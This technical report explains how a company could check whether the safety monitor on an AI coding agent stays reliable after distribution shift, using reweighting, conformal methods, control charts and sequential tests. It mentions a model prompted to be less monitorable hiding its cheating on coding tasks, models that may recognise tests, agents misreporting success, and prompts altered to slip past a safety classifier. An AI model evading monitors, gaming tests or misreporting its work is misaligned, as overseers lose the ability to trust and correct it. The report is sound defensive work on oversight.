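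Each row also covers only the version of the change that the company built. Results on Japanese sessions are weak evidence about Hindi ones. Adding files to a short session makes it longer, but it doesn't reproduce a real six-hour session in which the agent's earlier decisions affect what it does next.

A fixed set of attacks can't include methods that people develop after launch, so a pass in an adaptive row applies only to the attacks in that row.

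The monitored model could also behave differently during the test. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable, a monitor caught less of its cheating on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI concludes that a misaligned model might be able to make its monitorability results misleading. More test sessions would not solve this problem if the model could recognise them all as tests.

Finally, users will do things that nobody listed. Suppose they start using the coding agent to manage payroll, which is in none of the eight rows. The company will have thousands of payroll sessions within days, but at first no labels for them and no measured miss rate.

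## What can be inferred about performance after a shift

The hypothetical company cannot work out the monitor's miss rate on payroll sessions from unlabelled records alone, however many it collects.

Suppose in 100 of these sessions the agent changes an employee's bank details, and in another 100 it emails payslips to an outside accountant. The monitor flags every bank change and none of the emails. Whether an action was unauthorised depends on what the finance department allows, which is not in the session records. If the department allows only the emails, the monitor has missed nothing, but if it allows only the bank changes, the monitor has missed all 100 unauthorised actions.

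The records, the scores and the company's old test results are identical in the two cases. Any calculation that uses only these gives the same miss rate for both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Similarly, *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can ensure that estimates of a classifier's accuracy are calibrated on new data without specific assumptions about how the old and new data differ. It cites impossibility results from Ben-David and colleagues (2010).

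The company therefore has to obtain labels or assume something about the shift. Different assumptions allow different calculations, and unlabelled sessions can't confirm that the company has chosen the right assumption.

### Reweighting old cases under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the old labels remain correct, so the company can reuse them if it gives more weight to the kinds of session that have become more common. This is called importance weighting, and the weight is the density ratio:

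*w*(*x*) = how common sessions like *x* are in live use ÷ how common they were in the test

Suppose database work grows from 10% of sessions to 50%, and web development shrinks from 90% to 50%. The company has 400 labelled problem sessions in the old proportions:

| | Sessions | Missed | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 360 | 9 | 50% ÷ 90% = 0.56 | 200 | 5 |
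| Database | 40 | 4 | 50% ÷ 10% = 5 | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 13 | | 400 | 25 |

The miss rate was 3.25% in the test, but the estimate for the new mix is 25 ÷ 400, or 6.25%, which is above the company's limit.

The calculation weights web and database work by their shares of all sessions, so it assumes that unauthorised actions are equally common in both. If they were twice as common in database work, two-thirds of live unauthorised actions would occur there, and the estimate would be 7.5%.

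Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 40 database sessions. The effective sample size under weights is:

(Σ *w*)² ÷ Σ *w*²

For the table, the effective sample size is 400² ÷ 1,111, or 144, so the 400 sessions give an estimate about as precise as one from 144 sessions drawn directly from the new mix. If database work grew to 90% of sessions, the effective sample size would be 49.

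Importance weighting can adjust for familiar kinds of session becoming more or less common, but it needs some labelled examples of every kind the monitor now receives. The test contained no payroll sessions, so the denominator of their density ratio is zero and their weight is undefined.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to give each new case a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. If the set has one label, that label is the verdict, but if it has both labels or neither, the case should go to a reviewer.

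The developer gives each labelled case a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the true label. Suppose nine labelled sessions have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the company wants 80% coverage. The new session counts as a tenth case with an unknown score. The cut-off is the lowest score that covers eight of the ten cases, which is the eighth-lowest score, 0.8.

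Suppose the classifier gives a new session an 85% probability of being harmless. The label "harmless" then has a nonconformity score of 0.15 and goes into the set, while "unauthorised" has a score of 0.85, which is above the cut-off, and is left out. The company therefore lets the session continue.

Tibshirani and colleagues adapted this method to covariate shift in 2019 by weighting each case by its density ratio. Suppose the labelled session with a score of 0.9 is a database session with a weight of 3, and the other eight each have a weight of 1. If the new session also has a weight of 1, the total weight is 12, and 80% of that is 9.6. The sessions with scores up to 0.8 have a combined weight of only 8, so the cut-off rises to 0.9. The set now includes "unauthorised" as well as "harmless", and the session goes to a reviewer.

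If the new session is a database session with a weight of 3, the total is 14 and the cut-off has to cover 11.2. The nine labelled sessions contribute only 11, so no cut-off is high enough, and every such session goes to a reviewer, whatever its score.

With exact density ratios, the method guarantees the chosen coverage on average but, like conformal risk control, not for any particular set of labelled cases. The company would also have to calibrate on problem sessions alone, because high coverage, like high accuracy, can hide misses when problems are this rare.

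### When the weights have to be estimated

The developer rarely knows the density ratio, and usually estimates it by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If this classifier scores an old case as three times as likely to be new as old, the case gets a weight of about 3, after adjusting for any difference in the sizes of the two samples.

Leong tried this on four safety classifiers, using their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which each classifier represents a text. Each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, while the old sample had only 300 cases and the new one 200. For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated the old cases from the new perfectly, so every old case received the lowest weight allowed, 0.1.

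Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the correction did almost nothing. A developer who looked only for a low effective sample size would have missed this failure, because 300 weights of 0.1 give an effective sample size of 30² ÷ 3, or 300, the highest possible value.

A control experiment suggests why this happened. Leong split one classifier's ordinary inputs at random into a fake "old" sample and a fake "new" one. The second classifier still got 94% of its training cases right, but it did no better than chance on held-out cases (AUROC 0.53). It had memorised the samples, because 768 numbers per case were enough to tell a few hundred cases apart. The company can run the same check by testing its second classifier on sessions kept out of training. If the results are close to chance, the weights are mostly noise. If the classifier still separates the sessions perfectly, the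 old and new sessions may have too little in common for weighting to work.

Reducing each embedding to 32 numbers kept the weights for the two largest classifiers from collapsing under one kind of shift, a switch to public jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 64 numbers, the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both classifiers.

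These gains are weaker evidence than they look. Leong's labelled cases were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so the shift was not covariate shift alone. Leong also gave each new case a weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio. In the worked example, this shortcut would have produced a cut-off of 0.9 for the database session when no valid cut-off existed. Leong didn't measure how often the sets contained both labels. Such a set always covers the true label but gives no verdict, so part of the improvement may have come from giving fewer verdicts.

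### Declining to certify

A developer who cannot estimate the weights well enough needs a procedure that can report this. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for systems that answer some questions automatically and pass the rest to people. The operator sets two conditions for live traffic: a maximum error rate among automatic answers and a minimum share of questions answered automatically. Without the second condition, a system could meet the first by answering almost no questions automatically.

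The developer fixes a list of thresholds and sorts all inputs into groups before seeing the data. The procedure then works as follows:

1. It estimates each group's weight by dividing the group's share of live traffic by its share of the old data.
2. For each threshold, it calculates a cautious upper bound on the weighted error, with a margin for mistakes in the weights.
3. It calculates a cautious lower bound on the share of live questions answered. This needs neither labels nor weights.
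4. It certifies a threshold only if both bounds meet the operator's conditions. If none does, it reports whether the error condition or the minimum share was the obstacle.

The procedure needs more labelled cases as the minimum share gets closer to the highest share achievable at the permitted error. Halving the gap between the two shares roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

Liu and colleagues prove that knowing only an upper bound on the weights isn't enough. For any amount of data, there are situations in which a suitable threshold exists but every valid procedure will fail to certify one at least half the time. Their procedure avoids this by assuming that all inputs in a group have the same weight. If "database sessions" were one group, for example, long and short sessions would have to grow in number at the same rate. If long ones grew faster and the system made more mistakes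 on them, the certificate could be wrong, and the procedure could not detect the error.

The procedure issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 synthetic settings when given the true weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. All of these certificates met their conditions. Among methods without a guarantee for both conditions, weighted conformal prediction violated them significantly often in 40 settings, and treating the estimated weights as exact did so in 662. When the researchers moved a question-answering system from encyclopedia passages to news articles, the procedure issued no certificate. This was probably the right outcome, because a later analysis suggested that no threshold could have met both conditions.

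The procedure produced only eight certificates in 1,024 settings, so a company that used it should expect to collect new labels most of the time. "Not enough evidence" is still a useful third result for an acceptance test after a shift. The company could treat it like a failure, while knowing that more data might change the result.

### Estimating a new prevalence

Label shift is easier to handle in one respect, because the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The company can then estimate the new prevalence from the share of sessions the monitor flags:

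prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

This is the same correction the company used for labelling mistakes, with the monitor in place of the labeller. In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed a version for more than two classes that uses the whole confusion table. The developer lists how often the monitor gives each verdict for each true class, then solves for the mix of classes that would produce the verdicts seen in live use.

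The formula works well for fairly common problems. Suppose a second monitor looks for agents that misreport their success, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If it flags 8.4% of sessions, the prevalence is (8.4% − 5%) ÷ 85%, or 4%.

The estimate is useless for unauthorised actions. The company measured its false-alarm rate on 100,000 harmless sessions, so the rate is uncertain by about 0.01 percentage points, or 1,000 alerts over 10 million sessions. The estimate could therefore easily be wrong by 1,000 unauthorised actions when the true number is 100.

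Reviewers label every alert. If they confirm 285 unauthorised actions in a month instead of 95, the company can divide by the monitor's 95% recall and estimate that there were 300. This estimate is much more precise, but it depends on recall staying the same. If reviewers confirmed only 60, there might have been 63 unauthorised actions with the usual miss rate, or 100 with a miss rate of 40%. The company can't tell from the count alone whether the agent is behaving better or the monitor is missing more.

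Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the class mix changes and when the labels themselves change. They used a classifier that sorts users' requests by purpose and acts only when it seems reliable, with a target precision of 90%. They first raised the share of requests that fitted none of its categories to 30%. These are the results with the old thresholds and with two corrections:

| Method | Precision | Share of requests handled automatically |
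|---|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 75.3% | Not given |
| Reweighting with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Exact reweighting restored the required precision, but more than half of the requests then had to be handled another way. Estimated reweighting allowed more requests to be handled automatically but did not reach the required precision.

They then left the requests unchanged and turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors, which is concept shift. Since the inputs are the same, every density ratio equals 1 and reweighting changes nothing. When they changed 5% of those answers, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the classifier could handle only 51.7% of requests automatically. At 10%, even new labels did not produce a certificate in any run. Waiting for a drift alarm would not have solved the problem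 either. A check that labelled 5% of traffic detected a smaller change, of 2.5%, only 11.3% of the time.

### When labels arrive later

If the company eventually learns the correct labels, it can adjust the monitor as they come in. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this without assuming anything about the shift. In terms of the miss rate, the company keeps a working rate that it uses to set the threshold, and updates it after each problem case:

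new working rate = old working rate + *γ* × (target − error)

The error is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and *γ* controls the size of the steps. With a target of 5% and *γ* = 0.01, a miss cuts the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which lowers the threshold. A catch raises it by 0.05 points. Nineteen catches therefore cancel one miss, so over a long period the method settles at about one miss in 20.

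Starting from a working rate of 5%, the average miss rate over the first *T* problem cases will be within this distance of the target:

(0.95 + *γ*) ÷ (*γ* × *T*)

After one month and 100 cases, the distance is 96 percentage points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. It falls to 8 points after a year and to one point after eight years, or 9,600 cases. A larger *γ* reduces the distance faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

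A monitor can have a low average miss rate over a year and still perform very badly in one month. If it missed nothing for eleven months and then missed 60 of 100 unauthorised actions in the twelfth, after an update to the agent, its average monthly miss rate for the year would be 5%. The company's harm limit is also an average over months, but the company is unlikely to accept 60 unstopped actions in one month.

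The guarantee also has a drawback. Six misses in a row would take the working rate from 5% to below zero, and the method would then flag everything until the rate recovered. The company would have to pause every session, and its six reviewers could not keep up.

A more serious problem is that the company doesn't learn the labels of most misses. Reviewers see the alerts, so a method that relied on their labels would record about 95 catches a month and hardly any misses. Each catch would loosen the threshold a little. Within about a month the working rate would rise from 5% to nearly 10%, and it would keep rising. The company could use this method only if it labelled all sessions or a suitable random sample of them, and at this prevalence the sample would have to be very large.

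### Testing for deterioration without labels

Researchers have also built tests that try to detect a fall in performance from unlabelled data. Each replaces the missing labels with a signal that tends to accompany mistakes, such as low confidence.

The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues checks whether a classifier's accuracy on new data is no more than a chosen margin below its accuracy on the test data. The developer calculates 12 signals from the classifier's output, including its highest confidence and the gap between its top two classes. A simple model, trained on a separate labelled set, uses these signals to predict whether the classifier is right. The filter averages these predictions over the test data and over the new data, then compares the two averages with a statistical test. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

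The researchers ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions. In about 8,400 of them, the classifier's accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, and the filter never marked it as suitable in those cases. The filter made some mistakes when the fall was smaller.

The guarantee behind these strong results requires the predicted accuracy to be calibrated on the new data, which unlabelled data can't establish. Suppose the predicted accuracy is 85% on the test data and 72% on the new data, a fall of 13 points, but the true figures are 80% and 60%. With a margin of 15 points, the filter could pass the classifier even though its accuracy has fallen by 20. Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the new data to measure the error and adjust the margin. In this example, the predictions are 5 points too high on the test data and 12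 too high on the new data, so the adjusted margin is 15 + 5 − 12, or 8 points, and a predicted fall of 13 no longer passes.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between models instead of confidence. Their method, D3M, trains a classifier whose last layer describes a range of plausible models. The developer draws many models from that range, measures how often each disagrees with the main prediction, and records the highest rate. Repeating this on batches of familiar data shows how much disagreement is normal. In use, D3M raises an alarm if a new batch produces more disagreement than, for example, 90% of the familiar batches did.

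D3M doesn't need the training data once it is running, which is useful for hospitals that may not keep patient records on every device. The researchers trained a model on hospital admissions data to predict deaths within 14 days. Its performance barely changed over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on increasingly different mixes of ages, performance fell and D3M detected it.

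With small batches it was much less reliable. The table gives the share of real deteriorations that D3M detected, with results for Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data, in brackets:

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% (24%) | 25% (57%) | 69% (82%) |
| Everyday photographs | 40% (37%) | 45% (54%) | 74% (83%) |
| Tissue images | 89% (97%) | 93% (100%) | 99% (96%) |

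The heart disease results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases.

The suitability filter assumes that performance has fallen too far unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample usually gives "inconclusive". D3M assumes that nothing is wrong, and with 10 heart disease records it failed to flag 62% of real deteriorations. The filter's assumption is the right one for an acceptance decision, while D3M makes more sense as an extra alarm.

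Neither test would solve the company's payroll problem, because confidence and disagreement depend only on the inputs and the models. Both tests would give the same result whether the finance department had allowed the bank changes or the emails. The filter also measures accuracy, which is misleading when problems are this rare.

A more modest approach is to learn in advance how particular kinds of damage affect performance. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) added different amounts of haze and blur to labelled images of road signs and measured a classifier's accuracy at each combination. They then trained a second model to predict from an image whether accuracy would be above 70%, between 40% and 70%, or below 40%. A car could drive normally, slow down or stop depending on the prediction. The company could do the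 same with session length or missing logs. This approach uses labels collected beforehand, so it avoids the impossibility result, but only for changes that somebody thought to simulate.

For payroll, the company has to ask the finance department what it allows, label some sessions and test the monitor on them. For other shifts, the options are these:

| Shift | Data required | Guarantee available | Remaining gap |
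|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, known density ratio | Old labelled cases of every kind now in use | Chosen coverage on average, from weighted conformal prediction | Results for one set of labelled cases can be worse than the average |
| Covariate shift, estimated density ratio | Old labelled cases and unlabelled live ones | A certificate, if weights are equal within groups fixed beforehand | The procedure often certifies nothing, and unequal weights within a group can invalidate a certificate |
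| Label shift | Old error rates and the share of live cases flagged | A prevalence estimate that improves with more data | Tiny errors in the false-alarm rate overwhelm the estimate when problems are rare |
| Concept shift | New labels | An ordinary acceptance test on the new cases | Unlabelled data and old labels can't reveal the new error rate |
| Any shift, with labels arriving later | Labels for all cases or a suitable random sample | A long-run average error rate, from adaptive conformal inference | Any single month can be much worse |
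| Unknown shift, no new labels | Unlabelled live cases | None without an assumption linking confidence or disagreement to mistakes | Confident mistakes look the same as correct verdicts |

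## Control charts and sequential tests in operation

Once the monitor is in use, the company gets new figures every day, and some will look unusual by chance. The company needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. Factories have used such a rule, the control chart, for about a century.

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, drew the first control chart in 1924. He distinguished ordinary variation, which comes from many small causes that are always present, from special variation, which comes from a particular cause that somebody can find and remove. For example, the thickness of a metal part always varies a little, but a worn tool changes it in a way engineers can correct. Statistical process control means measuring a process repeatedly and acting only on signs of special variation.

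Shewhart's chart has a centre line at the usual average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause.

### A daily chart of alerts

The company's monitor screens about 333,000 sessions a day and raises about 333 alerts, leaving aside the three or so that are real. If alerts are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 18.25. The limits are:

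333 ± 3 × 18.25, or about 278 and 388

The average run length is the expected number of points before the chart raises an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed. A point falls outside three-sigma limits by chance about 0.27% of the time, so SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 1 ÷ 0.0027, or about 370 points. The company's daily chart would raise a false alarm about once a year on average, but there is about a 24% chance of one in the first 100 days.

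Real traffic is usually less regular than this. If the number of sessions halved at weekends, the count would drop to about 167 and the chart would raise an alarm every Saturday. The company can avoid this by charting alerts per session and recalculating the limits for each day's traffic. Alerts may also come in bursts, for instance when one user's script starts hundreds of similar sessions. The company should therefore estimate the daily variation from a few months of records instead of relying on the square root.

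More seriously, the chart can fail to show a large increase in unauthorised actions. Suppose an update to the agent causes 20 more of them a day, and the monitor misses them all. The company has 600 more unstopped actions a month, but missed actions raise no alerts, so the count stays at about 333. Even if the monitor caught all 20, the count would rise only to about 353, well within the limits. The reviewers would notice in that case, because they would confirm about 23 real alerts a day instead of 3.

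### Catching small lasting changes

A Shewhart chart judges each day separately, so it can take a long time to detect a small change that lasts. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive days. The company first converts each count to a number of standard deviations from the mean, *z* = (count − 333) ÷ 18.25, and then calculates:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *z* − *k*)

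The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting *k* each day stops ordinary variation from building up. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the chart should detect. No other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects a shift of that size sooner on average. A common default is *k* = 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation.

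An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent days more weight:

new average = *λ* × *z* + (1 − *λ*) × old average

Once the chart has run for a while, the usual limits are ±3 × √(*λ* ÷ (2 − *λ*)). With *λ* = 0.2, they are exactly ±1.

In this invented series, alerts rise by about 25 a day from day 5. Both charts start at zero, and the CUSUM has *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Day | Alerts | *z* | CUSUM | EWMA |
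|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 321 | −0.66 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 336 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 329 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 351 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 362 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 345 | 0.66 | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 368 | 1.92 | 3.15 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 357 | 1.32 | 3.97 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 349 | 0.88 | 4.34 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 371 | 2.08 | 5.92 | 1.12 |

Both charts raise an alarm on day 11, a week after the change began. No daily alert count comes near the Shewhart limit of 388. If alerts rose by one standard deviation, about 18 a day, the Shewhart chart would take about 40 days on average to detect the increase and the CUSUM about 10. The CUSUM is faster without raising more false alarms, which with these settings would be more than two years apart on average.

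This CUSUM detects only increases. The company also needs one for decreases, which adds −*z* − *k* each day, because a fall in alerts could mean that the monitor has stopped receiving part of the session record. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides free software that sets the limits of both kinds of chart for a chosen average run length.

### Why repeated tests eventually raise a false alarm

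If the company ran an ordinary statistical test each day, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79% after 30 days and 99.4% after 100. Rerunning the test each day on all the data so far would also eventually produce a false alarm, though usually later.

The company could apply the Bonferroni correction again, but it would need to know how many tests it will run, and so how long the monitor will be in use. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adds that this correction is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between tests on overlapping data.

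A control chart will eventually raise false alarms, and its design controls how often. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance that it *ever* raises one, however often somebody checks the result.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the monitor has become unacceptable. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, use this rule:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (miss − permitted miss rate))

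Here "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and must choose each stake before seeing the result. With a permitted rate of 5% and a stake of 4, a miss multiplies the wealth by 4.8 and a catch multiplies it by 0.8. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain.

By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler who can't expect to gain has at most a 1 in *c* chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by *c*. If the company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Two misses in the first two cases would trigger an alarm, as would three in the first ten.

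If the true miss rate rose to 20%, the wealth would reach 20 after about 22 cases. At 10%, however, a stake of 4 would be too large, and the wealth would tend to shrink even though the monitor was failing its requirement. Dubey and Huo therefore adjust the stake using past results.

The company could run this test on sessions it has planted in live traffic, because it knows their labels. But if the monitor missed only 2% of the first 150 planted sessions, the wealth would fall to less than a trillionth of its starting value, and the test would then take a long time to detect even a severe failure. One solution is to restart the test every month and raise the alarm level to 240. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 in 240 in any month and at most 5% over a year. With five planted sessions a day, the test would take about eight days to detect a rise to a 20% miss rate at the start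 of a month. If the rise came in the middle of a month, the test might not detect it until after the next restart.

Protection against false alarms can slow detection. Leong compared a betting test with an ordinary drift detector on 120 streams of classifier scores, each containing a sudden change. With the same reference data, the drift detector took an average of 27.5 prompts to raise an alarm and the betting test took 35.7.

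Dubey and Huo found a similar trade-off with CUSUM and a related chart. They set up both charts using the true miss rate after the change and chose limits that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm over 5,000 questions. The charts usually detected the change faster than the betting test, but after 20,000 questions without a change, they had raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs, compared with 3.6% for the betting test.

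### Testing whether performance has become worse

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the error rate on labelled test data with the rate in live use. They calculate an upper confidence bound for the test rate and a lower one for the live rate, and raise an alarm when:

lower bound on live error rate > upper bound on test error rate + tolerance

The live bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the developer can update it after each label or late batch of labels. The method doesn't assume any particular form of shift, and the live distribution may keep changing. The developer can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit. That would suit the company, which requires a miss rate below 5% rather than one close to the test result.

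When the live distribution keeps changing, the test tracks the average error rate since launch, which can hide a recent rise in errors. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of its first 1,000 problem cases and 20% of those that follow. The average won't pass 5% until another 200 problem cases have arrived. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This is again a control chart, so the developer should expect a false alarm eventually.

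Conformal test martingales apply the betting idea to any change in the data. The developer scores how unusual each new case is, then calculates a *p*-value, which is the share of cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as unusual. If the data haven't changed, the *p*-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet on unusual cases can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − *p*, which is 1.4 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.6 when *p* is 0.9. Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm.

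The weakness is that the data may change without any increase in errors. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address this by reweighting the old cases when the mix of inputs changes, as in weighted conformal prediction. One martingale tracks the inputs alone, while another uses both inputs and labels and adapts to mild changes in the inputs. They illustrate the method with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

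| What happens | Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale |
|---|---|---|
| More young adults, a group the model knows well | Detects a change | Adapts and stays quiet |
| Much older patients than in the training data | Detects a change | Raises an alarm |
| A new infection that is more severe in children | Stays quiet | Raises an alarm |

The combination of results helps the developer find the cause. For the coding agent, the rows might correspond to more database work, the first payroll sessions and a new rule about pushing code. But the weighted martingale needs labels and weights, and the weights are hard to estimate for inputs with many features. Prinster and colleagues report that earlier versions of their theory omitted a key assumption, which they have since added.

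### Choosing what to chart

A control chart can detect only changes that affect the quantity it tracks. The company has several options:

| Quantity | What the company needs | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as session length or tools used | Session records | The first payroll sessions | A new rule about familiar actions |
| Monitor's scores | Scores for all sessions | A new kind of session with unusual scores | Misses that score like ordinary sessions |
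| Alert rate | A count of alerts and sessions | Missing logs or a changed setting | New misses |
| Confirmed alerts | Reviewers' labels | More unauthorised actions of a familiar kind | A rise in misses, if the total also rises |
| Disagreement with a second monitor | A second monitor on every session | Misses that the second monitor catches | Cases that both monitors miss |
| Audited errors | Labels for a random sample | Misses of any kind that auditors recognise | Rare misses, possibly for months |

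The company already has labels for alerts, so the number of confirmed alerts is easy to chart. With an average of 95 a month, the three-sigma limits are about 66 and 124. If the miss rate rose from 5% to 30%, reviewers would confirm about 70 alerts a month, still within the limits. A fall below 66 would also be ambiguous, because the agent might be behaving better.

A second monitor could reveal the 20 new misses a day, but only if people check its alerts. In the earlier example, the second monitor caught four of the five actions that the first one missed. If it caught the same share of the new misses, it would flag 16 of them a day. These would be hard to see among up to 333 false alarms, but reviewers who checked every alert would confirm 16 real cases a day instead of about 4 a month. Checking every alert could as much as double the company's review workload.

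Random audits would find the problem much more slowly. If reviewers read 100 unflagged sessions a day, they would expect to find one of the new misses after about 167 days, by which time more than 3,000 would have occurred.

### Harmless and harmful change

A change in scores need not affect the monitor's decisions. For example, a software update might raise the scores of many harmless sessions from 0.1 to 0.2. If the threshold is 0.9, the monitor would still flag the same sessions as before.

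Dubey and Huo measured how two detectors respond to this kind of change. They studied systems that answer a question with a set of possible answers, where a miss means that the set leaves out the correct one. They simulated 2,000 streams of 5,000 questions, each with a change after question 2,000. Three of the changes altered the scores by different amounts but left every miss the same. These are the alarm rates:

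| Change in scores | Conformal test martingale | Betting test on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Large | 96.9% | 0.3% |

The martingale worked as designed, since the scores had changed. But a developer who took each alarm to mean that performance had fallen would nearly always have been wrong about the two larger changes.

When the miss rate rose from a permitted 10% to 12.3%, the betting test detected the change in 60.3% of streams, compared with 34.3% for the martingale. When the rate rose to at least 14.6%, both detected the change in at least 97% of streams. Dubey and Huo then replayed stored scores from a real language model. Alarms occurred in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. These runs repeatedly drew from small, fixed pools of questions, so results on new questions could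 be less clear-cut.

The company's main obstacle is a shortage of labels. For the increases to 14.6% or more, the betting test's median delay ranged from 139 to 1,101 labelled questions. The company has only about 100 real problem cases a month, so even if it could label every one, the same delays would range from about six weeks to eleven months.

### What a score-drift detector measured

Leong tested whether developers could use changes in scores to detect problems with safety classifiers without needing labels. The detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. This statistic is the largest difference between the two samples in the share of scores at or below any given value.

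The experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts that mixed languages. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts, at a level that about 3% of them exceeded.

Leong counted a change as detected if the detector raised an alarm after the change began and raised none on a matching stream without the change. By this definition, the detector succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100 scores, it took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect a change. The detector eventually raised an alarm on all 800 changed streams, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms.

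The detector's delays varied widely. Using the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier's scores, it detected a switch to public jailbreak prompts after 23.5 prompts on average, but using Llama Guard 3's scores, it took 93.9 to detect a switch to mixed-language prompts. A company would therefore need to test the detector on its own monitor.

It would also need representative harmless traffic. Leong ran DeBERTa on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and code. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the detector reacted to ordinary differences between the sources. If these rates applied to every block of 500 sessions, the company would have about 156 false alarms a day instead of 29. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

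The 86.8% figure measures the detection of changes in scores, not of lost accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the changed ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have scored the changed prompts higher and caused an alarm. Another of Leong's tests used 22 harmful prompts with added text that had made DeBERTa score them as safe. The classifier's scores for these harmful prompts looked like those for harmless ones, and the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The test was small, and the software accidentally cut off the added text in 4 of the 22 prompts, but it shows why normal-looking scores are weak evidence that a monitor is working.

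Detection also depends on how much of the traffic changes. In a simulation, the same detector caught the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts came from the changed source. CUSUM and EWMA needed only 4%, but took more than 900 prompts to detect it. At the company, 4% of a day's traffic would be more than 13,000 sessions, while the 20 new misses are 0.006% of that traffic. On mixed traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms nearly all the time in one run, but its false-alarm rate barely changed in another.

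### Lessons from medical monitoring

Hospitals face a similar problem when a model's prediction changes the outcome that would have tested it. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) consider a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors may arrange early follow-up for patients with a high predicted risk, which could prevent the return that the model predicted.

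Suppose the model marks 100 patients as high risk, and 40 of them would return to the hospital if they received no extra care. If follow-up appointments prevent 20 of those returns, the model's precision appears to fall from 40% to 20%, even though its predictions are as good as before. A control chart could then raise an alarm because the doctors had acted on correct predictions.

The company would make the same mistake if it counted an alert as real only when damage followed. Its monitor pauses a session before the action runs, so every alert that prevented damage would look false. Reviewers have to judge the proposed action instead. Even then, the monitor can affect the data by changing what users do. If they stop giving the agent tasks that often lead to pauses, the number of alerts will fall although neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

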